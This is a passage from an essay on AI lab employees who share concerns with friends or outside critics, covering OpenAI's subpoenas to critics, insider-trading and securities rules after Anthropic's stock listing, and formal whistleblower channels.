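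Tyler Johnston, who runs the watchdog group The Midas Project, said his organisation had received a demand for its communications with journalists, congressional offices, partner organisations, former employees and members of the public about OpenAI's restructuring. These groups include most of the people a critic might rely on for information.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, defended the subpoenas as a normal part of litigation. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's position, and OpenAI wanted to know who funded its critics and whether they were coordinating with him. Those were reasonable questions given Musk's interest in a rival lab, but asking for messages with students and former employees went well beyond what OpenAI needed to answer them. Joshua Achiam, who led an OpenAI team working on the company's mission, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great". Calvin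 said Encode had refused to hand over the private messages and had heard nothing more.

The engineer's friend could receive a similar demand. A court might narrow it, especially if it would expose political associations that the law protects, but he couldn't safely promise her that nobody else would ever read their messages. Once he expected a lawsuit, deleting relevant messages could create further legal problems. A journalist in California would have stronger legal grounds for refusing to name a source, and lawyers can usually protect confidential communications with clients. A nonprofit researcher may have neither protection, even if he can better understand what the engineer is telling him.

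The subpoenas could discourage insiders from talking to critics whether or not OpenAI meant them to. There is no evidence on how many conversations they prevented.

### When the lab's shares are on the stock market

If the engineer works at Anthropic, her friend could now use what she tells him to make money on the company's shares, which began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the company raised a record $81.3 billion and that its shares opened at $111.50, 34% above the offer price.

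OpenAI is still private. Estrada (2026) reports in *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* that the company filed confidentially in June for a possible listing, and that Altman ruled out 2026 partly because of safety concerns. *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026) puts the expected date in the first half of 2027.

Regulation FD now applies to Anthropic. When a listed company gives important non-public information to brokers, fund managers and similar professionals, or to shareholders who are likely to trade on it, the company must make that information public at the same time, or promptly afterwards if an executive disclosed it by accident. The rule seems to have removed much of the advantage stock analysts gained from school ties to managers.

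Regulation FD hardly affects what the engineer can tell a critic over dinner. It applies to people acting for the company, mainly senior officials and staff who regularly deal with investors, and expressly excludes employees who disclose information in breach of their duty to the company. Her friend the critic isn't a market professional either. The rule would, however, limit what Anthropic's chief executive could tell a friendly fund manager about a delayed model.

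Insider trading law is more relevant, and the Supreme Court developed part of it in a case about a whistleblower. In 1973 Ronald Secrist, a former officer of the insurance company Equity Funding, told the securities analyst Raymond Dirks that the company had invented many of its assets. He said regulators had failed to act on similar complaints from employees, and urged Dirks to investigate and expose the fraud. Dirks found employees who confirmed parts of the story and tried to get The Wall Street Journal to report it, but the paper didn't do so at the time. He also told clients and investors, some of whom sold their shares before the fraud became public.

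The SEC censured Dirks, but in *Dirks v. SEC* (1983) the Supreme Court overturned its decision. The court held that someone tipped by an insider inherits the insider's duty not to trade only if the insider broke that duty for personal benefit and the recipient knew or should have known this. Secrist wanted to expose a fraud and gained nothing from telling Dirks. The court added that giving a tip to "a trading relative or friend" could count as a benefit, because it resembles trading on the information and giving away the profit.

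*Salman v. United States* (2016) confirmed this. A banker passed information about mergers to his brother, who shared it with Bassam Salman, the banker's brother-in-law. Salman argued that the banker had received no money or anything else of value in return. The court unanimously upheld his conviction because a gift of inside information to a relative who is expected to trade on it is enough, even without payment.

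If the engineer wants to warn the public and her friend never trades, her position is much like Secrist's and she has little to fear from these cases. If her friend sells Anthropic shares the next morning, a prosecutor could argue that she had given him a gift. Their friendship would then count against them both, because it would make that argument more believable than if she had told a stranger at a regulator.

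The friend could break the law by trading on what the insider told him, even if she only meant to warn him. Under an SEC rule, he may owe her a duty of confidence if he agreed to keep the information secret, or if the two regularly share secrets, as close friends often do, and he should know that she expects him to keep this one. Trading on the information would breach that duty.

Trading on information is illegal only if the information is also important to investors. Courts consider both how likely an event is and how much it would matter. If a skipped test has a 1% chance of leading to a recall that would cut the share price by 20%, the expected loss is 0.2%, less than many shares move on an ordinary day. A test that showed the company had to withdraw its best model would be much more important. She and her friend won't always know which kind of information they have, so it is safest for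 him not to trade at all. He should also avoid passing the information to any donor who owns Anthropic shares. Nonprofits that talk to lab staff could bar their own employees from trading shares in those labs.

Anthropic's listing also affects the engineer's own interests. Dina (2026), in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*, reports that staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading. If she knows about an important unpublished problem, she may not be able to sell legally until it becomes public. Reporting it could reduce the value of the shares she still holds.

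But listing also gives her the protection of the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which covers employees who report suspected fraud against shareholders to a manager, a federal agency or a member of Congress. If Anthropic had told investors that it ran a particular test before every release, the Act might protect her for reporting that it had skipped the test before one of them. OpenAI staff don't yet have that protection, though they can report suspected securities violations to the SEC, whose whistleblower programme also covers private companies.

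### Good reasons to keep quiet

Labs have legitimate reasons to keep secrets from critics as well as competitors. An engineer may intend to tell only her friend, but he could pass the information to someone at a rival or, like Elon Musk, become a competitor himself. Trade secret law also protects only information that a company takes reasonable steps to keep secret, so a lab that tolerated regular leaks might weaken its claim against someone who stole its most valuable research.

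Some technical details are dangerous to share. If the engineer tells her friend which cyberattack test the lab skipped, and he writes about it while the model is on sale, he could show criminals where its safeguards are most likely to fail. Test questions about biological weapons may contain knowledge that very few people should have. Revealing a security weakness, even accurately, can do more harm than good if the lab still needs a week to fix it.

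The lab usually decides what counts as sensitive, so it can use security as a reason to hide embarrassing facts. The Illinois bill offers a partial solution. It lets developers remove information from published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

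The engineer could apply a similar principle when she reports the problem. An official would need to know that the lab's framework promised a test, that the lab released the model without running it, and which records would prove this. She wouldn't have to explain how the test works at first. Leaving that out would be much less dangerous than handing over the full test, although her confidentiality agreement probably also covers the fact that the lab skipped it.

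Secrecy can also help candour inside a lab, because staff might write less honestly about a model's weaknesses if they expected a colleague to repeat their words to an outside critic. The steel engineers von Hippel studied kept vital information from their rivals but shared much of the rest. A lab that clearly separated dangerous details from ordinary disagreements about safety would give its staff a better reason to respect the rules.

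### What private talk is for when the formal routes improve

A stronger formal channel could replace some private conversations. If the engineer trusts the Attorney General to protect her identity and investigate the missing test, she has less need to tell her friend the details. But she might still ask him whether the problem is serious or how to find a lawyer, and he might encourage her to report it.

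A friend's encouragement to report becomes more useful as the formal channel improves. Suppose friends persuade ten insiders to make official reports, and officials seriously investigate 16% of reports. That is close to the share of British advice-line callers who thought their first attempt had led to an investigation. The ten reports would then lead to 1.6 investigations on average. If officials investigated half, the reports would lead to five, with no extra effort from the friends. In either case, the friends wouldn't need to learn any trade secrets.

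Insiders will still take some worries to friends, because it is hard to report a manager who follows every rule but no longer listens to bad news. If better laws lead insiders to report specific problems through official channels, critics may hear mostly vague concerns from their friends and might mistake the lack of detail for a lack of serious problems.

There is no direct evidence yet on whether the new state laws have changed whom AI staff talk to. SB 53 requires California's attorney general to publish combined figures on reports from covered employees each year from 2027. Those figures will be more informative if researchers also survey lab staff on whether they first told a friend and whether that friend helped them report. If official reports increase while private consultations remain common, the formal channel is probably giving staff a way to act on those conversations. If staff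 increasingly report without consulting anyone outside, the formal channel is replacing those conversations.
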